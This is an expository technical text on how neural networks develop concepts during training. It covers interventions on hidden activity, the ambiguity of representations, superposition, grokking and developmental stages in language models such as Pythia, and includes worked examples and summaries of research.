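Adding a direction can be as informative as removing one. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann computed the difference between their network's typical activity with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted that difference. This let them reverse every answer about one feature without changing any answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one because its two values lay closer together in the network's activity. Although the hard feature accounted for little of the variance in that activity,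 it was just as necessary for answers about it.

### Abilities that appear inside first

Interventions may work before ordinary behaviour shows any sign of a concept. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied this in diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Their models had to draw an object from a description of its size and colour. The training pictures showed large red, large blue and small red circles, so drawing a small blue circle required combining size and colour in a new way. Separate classifiers checked each drawing's size and colour.

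With the ordinary description, some of five training runs produced small blue circles reliably after about 8,000 updates, and others never did. Park and colleagues then went back to saved checkpoints and either added a component for "blue" to the model's internal activity or exaggerated the blue in the description. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 updates. Neither worked much earlier, which suggests that the interventions revealed an ability the model had just acquired rather than creating one.

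Between 6,000 and 8,000 updates, the model apparently learned to connect the description to this ability. In runs that eventually succeeded, Park and colleagues replaced the part of earlier checkpoints that processes the description with the same part from the final checkpoint. With this change, the model drew the right pictures from an ordinary description starting at about the point in training when the other interventions began to work.

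In a test on photographs of faces, the model had still not learned to generate images of women with hats from an ordinary description after two million updates, but the researchers could make it do so by changing its internal activity.

The first grouped errors may therefore appear after the network has already formed the coarse concept. A researcher can look for an earlier start by repeating the intervention at each checkpoint, for example by shifting the network's activity for a dog picture towards its activity for vehicles and noting when its answers first change to vehicles. It is unknown whether classifiers show a similar delay, since drawing an unfamiliar combination is a different task from labelling a picture. Park and colleagues also point out that their concepts were simple and independent, while many real ones form hierarchies, as "dog" and "animal" do.

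## What errors cannot identify when representations are distributed

Errors alone cannot replace these checks inside the network, because two networks can make identical errors and still be organised differently. One line of algebra proves this for a two-layer linear network, the kind used earlier to predict the order of errors.

The network turns an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x and then into the output W₂W₁x. Take any invertible matrix Q with one row and one column per hidden unit, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output becomes

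(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂(Q⁻¹Q)W₁x = W₂W₁x.

The output for every possible input is the same as before, so every error is the same. Only the hidden activity has changed, from h to Qh. Neither a larger test set nor the full list of output scores can reveal the difference.

### The same errors from three hidden layers

Suppose a network has two hidden units and two outputs, an "animal" score and a "bird" score. In one version of the network, the first unit separates animals from plants and the second separates birds from fish. Another version mixes the two units' activities by a 45-degree rotation, and a third multiplies the second unit's activity by 3. In both of these, the output weights change to keep the outputs the same.

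| | Separate units | Rotated by 45° | Second unit × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 3) |
| Salmon | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | (1, −3) |
| Oak and rose | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (−1, 0) |
| Animal score | first unit | (first + second) / 1.41 | first unit |
| Bird score | second unit | (second − first) / 1.41 | second unit / 3 |
| Distance from canary to salmon | 2 | 2 | 6 |
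| Distance from canary to oak | 2.24 | 2.24 | 3.61 |

All three networks give the canary scores of 1 and 1, the salmon 1 and −1, and both plants −1 and 0, and they do not distinguish the oak from the rose. But someone who recorded single units in the rotated network would probably call the first a fish unit and the second a bird unit, and would find no unit devoted to animals.

The rotation preserves every distance between items, so a similarity analysis gives the same result for the first two networks. The stretch changes the distances, and in the third network the canary is closer to the oak than to the salmon, although the network still scores the canary and the salmon as animals.

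Any invertible Q preserves whatever can be computed as a weighted sum of the activity. If a linear probe separates animals from plants in one version, a probe with suitably changed weights gives the same outputs in every other version. The researcher has to refit the probe, though, because the old weights no longer match the activity.

Removing a direction can have different effects in networks that behave identically, so interventions can reveal differences that don't show up in the original errors. Suppose a fourth version adds the first unit's activity to the second, so that the canary becomes (1, 2), the salmon (1, 0) and the plants (−1, −1). Removing the direction between the average animal and the average plant sets every animal score to zero in the first network. In the fourth, it leaves the canary with a score of −0.5 and the salmon with 0.5.

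### What training rules out

The algebra shows which hidden layers are possible, but training makes some of them much more likely than others. For a single mode, let c and d again be its strengths in W₁ and W₂. Gradient descent in small steps changes c² and d² at the same rate, because

c × dc/dt = d × dd/dt = cd(s − cd)/τ.

The difference c² − d² therefore stays constant. If both strengths start near zero, they must end up nearly equal. If c starts at 3 and d at 0, the network can learn the animal–plant mode, whose strength is √3, but finish with c at about 3.05 and d at 0.57. A penalty on large weights also favours equality, since c² + d² is smallest for a given product when c = d. With several modes, if the starting weights are small or large weights are penalised, the remaining ambiguity in the representation is mainly rotations and reflections, which do not alter distances.

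The timing of errors also gives some information about Q. A mode's strength in the whole network changes at the rate (c² + d²)(s − cd)/τ. Changing c and d from 1 and 1 to 3 and 1/3 leaves the output unchanged but raises the first factor from 2 to 9.1, so the next updates have a larger effect. Rotations cannot be detected this way. If a researcher rotates a network's starting weights, plain gradient descent gives the rotated and original networks the same outputs after every update, so their errors agree at every checkpoint.

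Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full set of weights with which a two-layer linear network can solve a task. Most of these solutions allow almost any arrangement of the items' hidden patterns. For a task about a hierarchy of items, Braun et al. chose weights that arranged these patterns in the outline of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct. Solutions with the smallest possible weights fix the similarities between items completely, as do solutions with the smallest combination of hidden activity and output weights. These two kinds of solution generally give different similarities, so a network of one kind may not match a network of the other, even when both compute the same function.

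They then moved networks at random among solutions to the same task. When a network's representational similarities were not fixed, their correlation with another network's fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two computed the same function. A linear decoder fitted at the start soon failed. Representational similarity was therefore a poor guide to whether two networks computed the same function, unless something had already limited the possible solutions.

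Braun and colleagues proved that resistance to noise in the weights forces a network to organise its hidden layer around the task, because large weights and large hidden activity amplify such noise. Low error on a second dataset and resistance to noise in the inputs do not force this organisation. The result suggests a behavioural test that goes beyond ordinary errors by adding small random changes to the weights and measuring how quickly performance falls. This test gives indirect evidence about the hidden layer, but it would not reveal a rotation.

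### Nonlinear networks with identical outputs

The 45-degree rotation does not usually work in a network of ReLUs. Each unit sets its own negative values to zero, so mixing two units before that step changes the result. The researcher can still change the network in other ways that leave its answers exactly the same. She can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. She can also duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a unit whose outgoing weights are zero. The added unit might respond only to animals.

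The hidden layer can vary even more if only the chosen labels have to stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST digits, then adjusted it until its hidden activity for 1,024 pictures, displayed as an image, showed two elephants. The network still gave every training picture the same label as before, so the labels constrain the hidden layer very little. Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce elephants, though, and the demonstration doesn't measure how often strange layers occur.

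*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides a less artificial comparison. It studies small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour, so one picture shows a network's complete behaviour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, to draw the same skull.

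The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but their hidden units differ. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network often produces an orderly variation, such as a wider mouth, but doing so in the trained network distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because the network represents one regularity in several separate pieces, and entangled, because those pieces also affect unrelated features.

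Kumar and colleagues think the trained network is unlikely to be a rotated version of the tidy one, because its units contain fine patterns that look nothing like a skull. They also looked at combinations of units and changed the weights in random directions, and the difference between the networks persisted. The evidence covers only three bred pictures, and the two networks in each pair differ in their whole history, including many choices by people. Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis.

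For coarse concepts, the comparison gives another reason to care whether a classifier has one animal feature or separate dog and cat detectors. The two networks could give identical answers, but further training might affect them very differently.

### Clock and pizza

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and described two ways in which they did it. Both place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" method adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b. The "pizza" method averages their positions, which gives a point inside the circle, and then works out which slice of the disc contains that point. The scores for a possible answer c are

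clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest at the correct answer, but the pizza score shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides. On a 12-hour face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10, so the method cannot tell them apart.

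The trained networks avoid this failure by using several circles with different spacings. Both clock and pizza networks reached full accuracy, so they made no errors that could distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues produced informative errors by keeping only some of the circles. With one circle, a pizza network answered 32.8 per cent of problems correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, while a clock network reached 100 per cent.

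Later work disputes that these are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of a single, more abstract procedure. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined groups of units that shared a spacing in the trained models released by Zhong and colleagues. In both models, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in such a group's activity, and the points formed a disc, the shape expected of the pizza method. Results from hundreds of newly trained networks supported the conclusion that the supposed clock and pizza architectures learn nearly the same thing.

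The same study found a clearer contrast in a network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added or averaged together. Its activity formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which took four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard even this as the same family of solution, since flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc. The number of distinct algorithms depends partly on how much detail the description includes. Researchers who can inspect every weight still disagree about this, so we should not expect to settle it with a confusion matrix.

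### More concepts than units

A network can also represent more features than it has units, an arrangement called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates it in small networks that squeeze a list of features f into fewer hidden units and then try to recover the list:

h = Wf

recovered features = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each feature has its own direction in the hidden layer. Two units allow only two directions at right angles, so additional features must overlap with others. The overlaps are the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that these entries become substantial when many features share few units. Sharing units this way is useful if most features are absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

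Five features in two units can point in five directions spaced 72 degrees apart. Suppose "wings" lies between "wheels" and "leaves". A picture with wheels alone gives a recovered score of 1 for wheels and cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for wings. A bias of −0.31 removes the false signal. Now suppose a truck is parked among trees, so wheels and leaves are both present:

| Feature | Actually present | Score before the bias | Score after the bias and ReLU |
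|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | no | 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Wheels | yes | 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 | 0 |
| Leaves | yes | 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 | 0 |

The network detects the one feature that is absent and fails to detect the two that are present. If later layers use wings to recognise birds, it may classify the truck as a bird. This error crosses the boundary between animals and vehicles, although the network has fully formed features for both. If different features overlapped in the same way, the network could instead confuse classes within a group, which would look like the effect of a coarse concept.

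Training again from different starting weights helps detect such accidents. The five features in this example are interchangeable, so the starting weights decide which ones become neighbours, and another run should produce different confusions. The researcher can also compare pictures of trucks with and without trees. If the error occurs only when the two features appear together, interference is a better explanation than a general failure to separate the groups. It is uncertain how far the example applies to image classifiers, and *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that it is very unclear what carries over from its small networks to real ones.

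### Structure that forms while errors stay flat

The networks so far have had fixed weights. During training, a network can also build useful structure without any change in its errors. The slow start of each mode in the linear network is a mild case. With a starting strength of 0.001, the animal–plant mode stays below 6 per cent of its final strength for about the first 63 per cent of the time it takes to reach half that strength.

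Sparse parity is a much stronger case. Each input is a row of bits, here either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of a few of them, which the learner has to identify. If the label is the product of two bits out of five, knowing one of the two doesn't help predict it, because the other reverses the answer half the time, so no partly correct solution reduces the errors.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) asks whether networks find the right bits by luck. Its analysis of a single ReLU shows why they don't need luck. Suppose the unit's five weights all start at 1, and it is trained to make its output agree in sign with the label. Averaged over all 32 inputs, the first update raises the weights of the two relevant bits by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three by 1/16. The unit can't compute the product of the two relevant bits on its own,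 but its weights already show which bits they are.

In experiments with up to 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant, many kinds of network solved the task, usually after a long plateau and then a rapid fall in error. None of a million training runs on a small problem succeeded unusually early, though some would have if the search were random. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and little on the order of the examples. Barak and colleagues measured progress by the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which rose gradually during the plateau. They also proved, for a simplified network and a task with at least three relevant bits, that the share of training time spent at an error of 49 per cent or more approaches 100 per cent as the number of bits grows.

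Grokking is a delayed improvement on new examples, long after a network has learned its training examples perfectly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. It trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, and its accuracy on the rest jumped after about 10,000 epochs. Analysis of the finished network showed that it used waves of five frequencies to add the numbers around circles. From this, Nanda and colleagues built two measures and applied them to earlier checkpoints:

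- *Restricted loss* keeps only the five frequencies in the output scores. It falls as they become sufficient for solving the task.
- *Excluded loss* removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training examples. It rises as the network comes to depend on them.

| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 (memorisation) | falls | high | high | falls |
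| 1,400–9,400 (circuit formation) | flat | flat | begins to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 (cleanup) | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network replaced memorised answers with a general method while its ordinary losses stayed flat. It improved suddenly later, when weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, removed what remained of the memorised solution.

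Saving probabilities instead of top answers would not have solved the problem. Scoring thresholds can hide gradual progress, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also identifies them as a source of apparent jumps. But loss has no such threshold, and it stayed flat here too.

The measures were also limited because Nanda and colleagues had to know the final five frequencies before they could look for them in earlier checkpoints. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

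Researchers in 2025 and 2026 looked for more general signs. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found that transformers on a plateau tended to produce repetitive outputs, and that their hidden representations of different tokens became nearly parallel. Attention to the right parts of the input improved gradually before the loss fell. Errors on a plateau can therefore have a recognisable form even when their number is constant. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the loss on each example into contributions from different directions in the weights, then finds when each contribution accelerates most. This can locate a sudden change that isn't visible in the total loss.

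Akash Kumar's *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) studied an optimiser whose steps stay the same length however small the gradient becomes. In all 33 configurations, the loss oscillated for thousands of steps while the network's sensitivity to its inputs was aligned, or becoming aligned, with the directions that determined the correct output. Kumar also proved that, in a simplified model with infinitely many units, the optimiser can find those directions exactly while the loss stays within 1 per cent of its initial value.

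He also tested whether the directions were useful by restricting the hidden weights to them and refitting the output weights. In the six clearest configurations, the network's ordinary training loss was about 5 to 11 times the loss after refitting. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) likewise uses refitting to distinguish a network that has acquired the relevant directions from one that uses them well. For an image classifier, the equivalent is to train a linear probe for the fine classes on the last hidden layer. If the probe's errors are strongly grouped and the network's errors are not, the layer contains a distinction that the output weights do not yet use.

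Parity and modular addition probably exaggerate the risk that errors will miss a coarse concept. Computing half of a parity doesn't reduce a network's loss, but separating animals from vehicles does, even before the network can distinguish the individual classes. The errors should therefore show such a distinction once it reaches the outputs, though this may be some time after it began to form.

### What errors still constrain

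Errors are still informative despite these results. In the linear network, the outputs determine the product W₂W₁, at least for the inputs tested, and the modes and their strengths are properties of that product. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ doesn't change the outputs, the product, the modes, or their strengths. So if the salmon's score for flying rises and then falls as the theory predicts, this is equally good evidence for a temporary animal–plant distinction for every Q.

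The outputs also set a minimum for what the hidden layer contains. Suppose a weighted sum of the output scores, with weights v, separates animals from plants. Since the output is y = W₂h,

v · y = (W₂ᵀv) · h.

The sum on the right is a weighted sum of hidden activity, so a linear probe on the hidden layer must be able to make the same separation. The reverse does not hold, as the previous section showed. In a nonlinear network, less is guaranteed about early layers, where the information must be present but a linear probe may fail to recover it.

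A coarse concept defined by behaviour therefore doesn't need its own unit or direction. A network that reliably separates animals from vehicles on new pictures, but can't yet tell dogs from cats, has such a concept even if hundreds of overlapping features produce it. Requiring an animal unit as well would make the concept's location part of its definition.

The behavioural definition supports predictions about how the same network will answer similar pictures. As the two skulls illustrate, it supports much weaker predictions about what will happen after further training, damage or a change to one feature. Someone who needs those predictions has to make the changes and record the errors that follow.

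## Applying the method to language models

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and a vocabulary usually contains tens of thousands of them. If "The vet examined the" is followed by "dog" and the model gave "horse" a higher probability, the error is little evidence of what the model has learned, because "horse" would have been a good continuation too. A confusion matrix would not help much either, because with 50,000 tokens it would have 2.5 billion cells, nearly all of them empty. Researchers therefore compare the model's whole set of probabilities with those of very simple predictors and record which predictor it most resembles at each checkpoint.

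### Unigram and bigram predictors

The unigram predictor doesn't use the preceding text. It assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training data, so it is the optimal constant solution for language. The bigram predictor uses only the last token and assigns each possible next token a probability equal to how often it follows that token in the training data. An n-gram predictor uses the last n − 1 tokens.

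The usual measure of how far one set of probabilities, P, lies from another, Q, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = sum over tokens x of P(x) log₂[P(x)/Q(x)].

Its unit is the bit, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical.

Suppose a language has four words. "The" makes up half of all text, "dog" a quarter, and "cat" and "saw" an eighth each. Right after "the", the frequencies are 1/8 for "the", 1/2 for "dog", 1/4 for "cat" and 1/8 for "saw". The table gives made-up probabilities that a model might assign to the word after "the dog saw the", and their divergence from the two predictors.

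| Checkpoint | the | dog | cat | saw | From unigram | From bigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Early | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Middle | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Late | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 2.06 | 1.17 |

For example, the early divergence from the unigram predictor is 0.45 log₂(0.45/0.5) + 0.30 log₂(0.30/0.25) + 0.13 log₂(0.13/0.125) + 0.12 log₂(0.12/0.125) ≈ 0.01. The model first approaches the unigram predictor, then the bigram predictor, and finally moves away from both because it has begun to use the earlier words, since a dog that sees an animal probably sees a cat. A low divergence from a predictor therefore shows when the model has learned what that predictor captures, and a later rise shows when it goes further. Researchers average the divergence over many positions in real text.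 They also need to state its direction, since D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) usually differ. For the late checkpoint and the bigram predictor, the reverse divergence is 1.38 instead of 1.17.

Much of this research uses Pythia, a family of open language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports typical KL divergences between models, which help in judging whether a difference is large. Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differ only in their random seed are about 0.1 bits per byte of text apart by the end of training. Early in training, checkpoints 1,000 updates apart typically differ by 0.05 to 0.1 bits per byte, and later by 0.01 to 0.05. A change smaller than the difference between seeds is therefore weak evidence of a new stage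 unless it recurs in several runs.

The order in the table also occurs in real models. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds that trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models all encode the unigram frequencies along a single direction. In Pythia, this direction appears within the first few thousand updates. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes earlier work in which five small GPT-2 models first tracked unigram probabilities most closely, then bigram probabilities, then those of longer n-grams, up to at least n = 5.

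### From bigrams to the induction circuit

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) connected this order to changes inside a small transformer. The model had two attention layers and about 3 million parameters, and was trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. By update 900, its predictions were about as close to the bigram predictor as they would ever be. The cross-entropy between the two was only 0.3 nats (0.43 bits) above its minimum, and this excess is the KL divergence of the model from the bigram frequencies.

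Between updates 900 and 6,500, the model learned common sequences of three and four tokens. It also began to use the positions of tokens, which a bigram predictor doesn't need. Hoogland and colleagues found that setting the position signals to zero now increased the loss.

The model then formed an induction circuit, which continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. Suppose a story mentions Vera Lindqvist, and later "Vera" appears again. A bigram predictor has little reason to choose "Lindqvist", because the name is rare in the training data. An induction circuit finds it in two steps:

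1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Lindqvist" now carries the information that "Vera" came before.
2. In the second layer, an induction head at the new "Vera" finds the position that carries this information and raises the probability of the token there, "Lindqvist".

The heads formed in the same order. Previous-token heads began to develop at update 6,500, and induction heads developed between updates 8,500 and 17,000, when the model also became better at using earlier text. These heads had begun to write to and read from shared directions before update 6,500, without any measurable change in attention or output.

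### What the local learning coefficient adds

Hoogland and colleagues chose these boundaries using the local learning coefficient (LLC), not the model's predictions. The LLC measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a checkpoint. For a single weight w whose best value is zero, a loss of w² stays below a small value ε over a range of width 2ε^(1/2), while a loss of w⁴ does so over a range of width 2ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the second range is ten times as wide. The LLC is the exponent of ε, which is 1/2 for the first loss and 1/4 for the second. With many weights, the volume of nearby settings with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^LLC, apart from a logarithmic factor. A low LLC means that the weights can change in many ways with little effect on the loss, so the LLC also serves as a measure of the model's complexity.

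Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights. The estimate instead comes from a random walk that starts at the checkpoint, favours low loss and stays close to its starting point:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint),

where n is the number of examples and β sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. If the loss hardly rises as the weights wander, the LLC is low. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the estimates over training and placed a boundary wherever the curve was briefly level. The first version of the study, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), gives the changes between boundaries:

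| Updates | Main change found | Change in loss | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | bigrams | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| 900–6,500 | common longer sequences | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| 17,000–50,000 | none identified | −0.34 | +1.77 |

Between updates 6,500 and 8,500 the loss fell only slightly, but the LLC changed direction. Someone watching only the loss could easily have missed this period. Researchers can compute the LLC without first knowing the finished mechanism, which the progress measures for modular addition require. But the LLC shows only that something has changed, so researchers still have to find out what.

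Hoogland and colleagues call all five periods stages, but they use the word for periods of change between brief plateaus, which is almost the opposite of its meaning here. Some of these periods are long, so the table does not establish a series of stable behaviours separated by fast transitions. The LLC is also strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not at one, although the estimates were stable in practice. Other training runs gave similar divisions, but Hoogland and colleagues present the model as a case study and do not claim that the sequence is universal.

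Later work has explained parts of the sequence. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) trained a simplified transformer on artificial text with a five-token vocabulary, in which each token depended on the two before it. At the first plateau, both first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and the model behaved like a bigram predictor. One head then shifted to the token before that, and the model began to use both preceding tokens. The study connects these plateaus to near-stationary points of the loss, much like the saddles of linear networks. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) starts from the same five periods in natural text and still lists the main change in the fifth as undetermined.

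### Testing models on artificial text

A model may resemble a bigram predictor on average and still use other information. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by measuring the loss of Pythia models on long artificial texts generated by unigram and bigram predictors fitted to the Pile. These texts match the Pile's frequencies of single tokens or adjacent pairs but lack its longer patterns.

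On both kinds of text, the loss reached a low point between updates 64 and 256, rose until about update 1,024, and then fell again. The low point came earlier for unigram text than for bigram text. The rise suggests that the models' predictions had begun to reflect patterns found in real text but missing from the artificial text. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which the model adapts its predictions to the statistics of the preceding text. In the largest model, the loss on bigram text did not fall over the course of a sequence until after update 8,000. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, but the curve shows that two checkpoints with the same loss on bigram text can have quite different abilities.

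Belrose and colleagues also proved that n-gram frequencies are equivalent to the statistical moments of text when each token has its own input unit. Learning unigrams before bigrams is therefore comparable to learning the average brightness of pixels before the correlations between them. The researchers tested the comparison on image classifiers by editing CIFAR-10 pictures of one class to have the pixel averages and correlations of another. After about 1,000 updates, one network labelled more than 40 per cent of the edited pictures as the second class. By the end of training, such edits had much less effect.

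Images of trucks edited to have the pixel statistics of dogs provide a control for the distinction between animals and vehicles. If the network classifies the edited images as animals at an early checkpoint, its coarse distinction depends largely on those statistics.

### Longer context is not broader meaning

The progression from unigrams to bigrams to longer sequences describes how much of the preceding text a model uses. It isn't evidence that the model has learned a coarse semantic category such as "animal". A bigram table can list "dog" and "cat" after "feral" because both pairs are common, without connecting the two words. The table's knowledge is fine-grained in that sense, because every pair of words has its own entry.

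Categories may still help a network to learn such a table. "Dog" and "cat" share many next words, such as "ate" and "slept", but "barked" usually follows only "dog". If the theory of progressive differentiation applies, the network should learn the shared pattern first and for a while give "barked" too much probability after "cat". This would correspond to the error of predicting that a salmon can fly. A predictor that counts word pairs would not make this error, because "cat barked" is rare.

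A researcher can look for the error by tracking the probability of "barked" after "cat" and after "truck" through the first few hundred updates, dividing both by the overall frequency of "barked". A temporary rise after "cat" but not after "truck" would suggest that the network was treating animals alike. This would be better evidence than a confusion between pictures of dogs and cats, because each token has its own input, as each item does in Rumelhart's network. The prediction is uncertain because the exact theory assumes linear units and equally frequent items, whereas some words are thousands of times more common than others. Comparing the network with a bigram predictor at the end of the bigram phase cannot show whether the network used categories earlier, because the same table could have formed with or without them.

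### Scoring the right kind of word

For contexts longer than one word, a researcher can replace the within-group share of errors with the total probability the model gives to the words in a group, such as cities, and compare that total with the probability of the exact word. The total is always at least as large as the probability of any one word in the group, so, as with group accuracy, a higher value is not by itself evidence of a coarse concept. Common words also tend to get higher probabilities in any context.

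Let U be the unigram frequency and P the model's probability. How much the context raises the probability of the exact word then splits into two parts:

log₂[P(word)/U(word)] = log₂[P(group)/U(group)] + log₂[(P(word)/P(group)) / (U(word)/U(group))].

The first part, the group gain, measures how much the context favours this kind of word. The second, the word gain, measures how much the context favours the exact word over others of the same kind. Suppose city names make up 0.2 per cent of all tokens, "Lisbon" makes up 1 per cent of city tokens, and the text is "The capital of Portugal is".

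| Checkpoint | P(any city) | P(Lisbon) | Group gain | Word gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Late | 0.90 | 0.72 | 8.8 | 6.3 |

At the middle checkpoint, the model has learned only that a city should come next, which is how a coarse concept would appear. "Lisbon" is 125 times as probable as its frequency predicts, but the word gain is zero, so the higher probability doesn't reflect early knowledge of Portugal.

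The unigram correction is not enough, because the last word alone may favour a group. For instance, "in" often precedes a place name. The researcher can replace U with the bigram frequencies, or use pairs of texts that end in the same words. A bigram or trigram predictor would make the same predictions after "The vet examined the" and "The mechanic examined the", because both end in "examined the". The researcher calculates the log-odds of animals against vehicles for each text and subtracts one from the other, which cancels any advantage that common words have in both texts.

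Even then, the model may only have learned separately that "vet" goes with "dog" and that "vet" goes with "cat". She should search the training data for animals that rarely or never occur near "vet" and score only those. If their probability also rises, the model has extended the pattern to the group, because separate word pairs cannot explain the rise. Random word lists with the same frequencies provide a baseline, as random groups of classes do for pictures. She also has to fix the lists in advance, leave out ambiguous words such as "bat", and multiply the probabilities of successive tokens when a word has more than one.

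### The nearest checkpoint studies

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tracked such group sums and exact words through training. The closest, *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026), examined 450 checkpoints of a small GPT-2 model. It used sentences with a verb of giving, such as "sell", or a verb of motion, such as "walk", that continue with "to the". The next word is usually a person after a verb of giving and a place after a verb of motion. Since the last two words are always the same, differences in the model's predictions must come from earlier in the sentence.

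Jian and Manning averaged the model's predictions for each verb and compared verbs by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence. Predictions for the two classes of verbs began to differ about 50 updates before predictions for verbs of the same class did. The difference between the classes peaked around update 3,000, while differences within each class kept growing until the end of training. For another pair of classes, both kinds of difference began at the same time. The results held for three random seeds.

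When Jian and Manning replaced the model with counts of the words near each verb, individual verbs differed first and the classes became clear only with more data. This makes it less likely that the classes appeared to separate first in GPT-2 only because a large difference between classes is easier to detect than small ones within them. The measure also has no threshold that could make gradual learning look like a jump. The result is good evidence that GPT-2 learned something shared by a class of verbs early in training, but it doesn't show how much probability GPT-2 gave to people or places as a group.

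*LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tests knowledge about categories, such as that airplanes are fast, but scores one target word at a time. The score is the target's log probability minus the log probability of the most probable token. Suppose a model gives 20 animals 4 per cent each and "old" the remaining 20 per cent. Each animal scores −1.6, even though animals receive 80 per cent of the probability. The measure is more useful for testing whether context changes a prediction in the right way. In the smallest Pythia model, a supporting context, such as strong engines, made "fast" more likely in 81.9 per cent of tests. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, it did so in only 51.3 per cent, about chance level. A model can therefore associate a category with a property without adjusting the association to the context.

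### One dictionary for all checkpoints

All these scores require the researcher to choose the categories. She can instead use a sparse autoencoder to look for categories in the network's activity. It represents each activity pattern as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. This helps when a layer represents more features than it has units, which is called superposition. But if she fits a separate dictionary to each checkpoint, she has to work out which features correspond across checkpoints.

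Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided this with a crosscoder, which fits one dictionary to all checkpoints together. They passed the same text through 32 checkpoints of a Pythia model and recorded the activity a_t(x) of one middle layer for each token x at each checkpoint t. An encoder combines all 32 patterns into a single list of feature strengths, and a separate decoder for each checkpoint reconstructs its activity:

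f(x) = σ(sum over t of E_t a_t(x) + b)

reconstructed a_t(x) = D_t f(x) + b_t.

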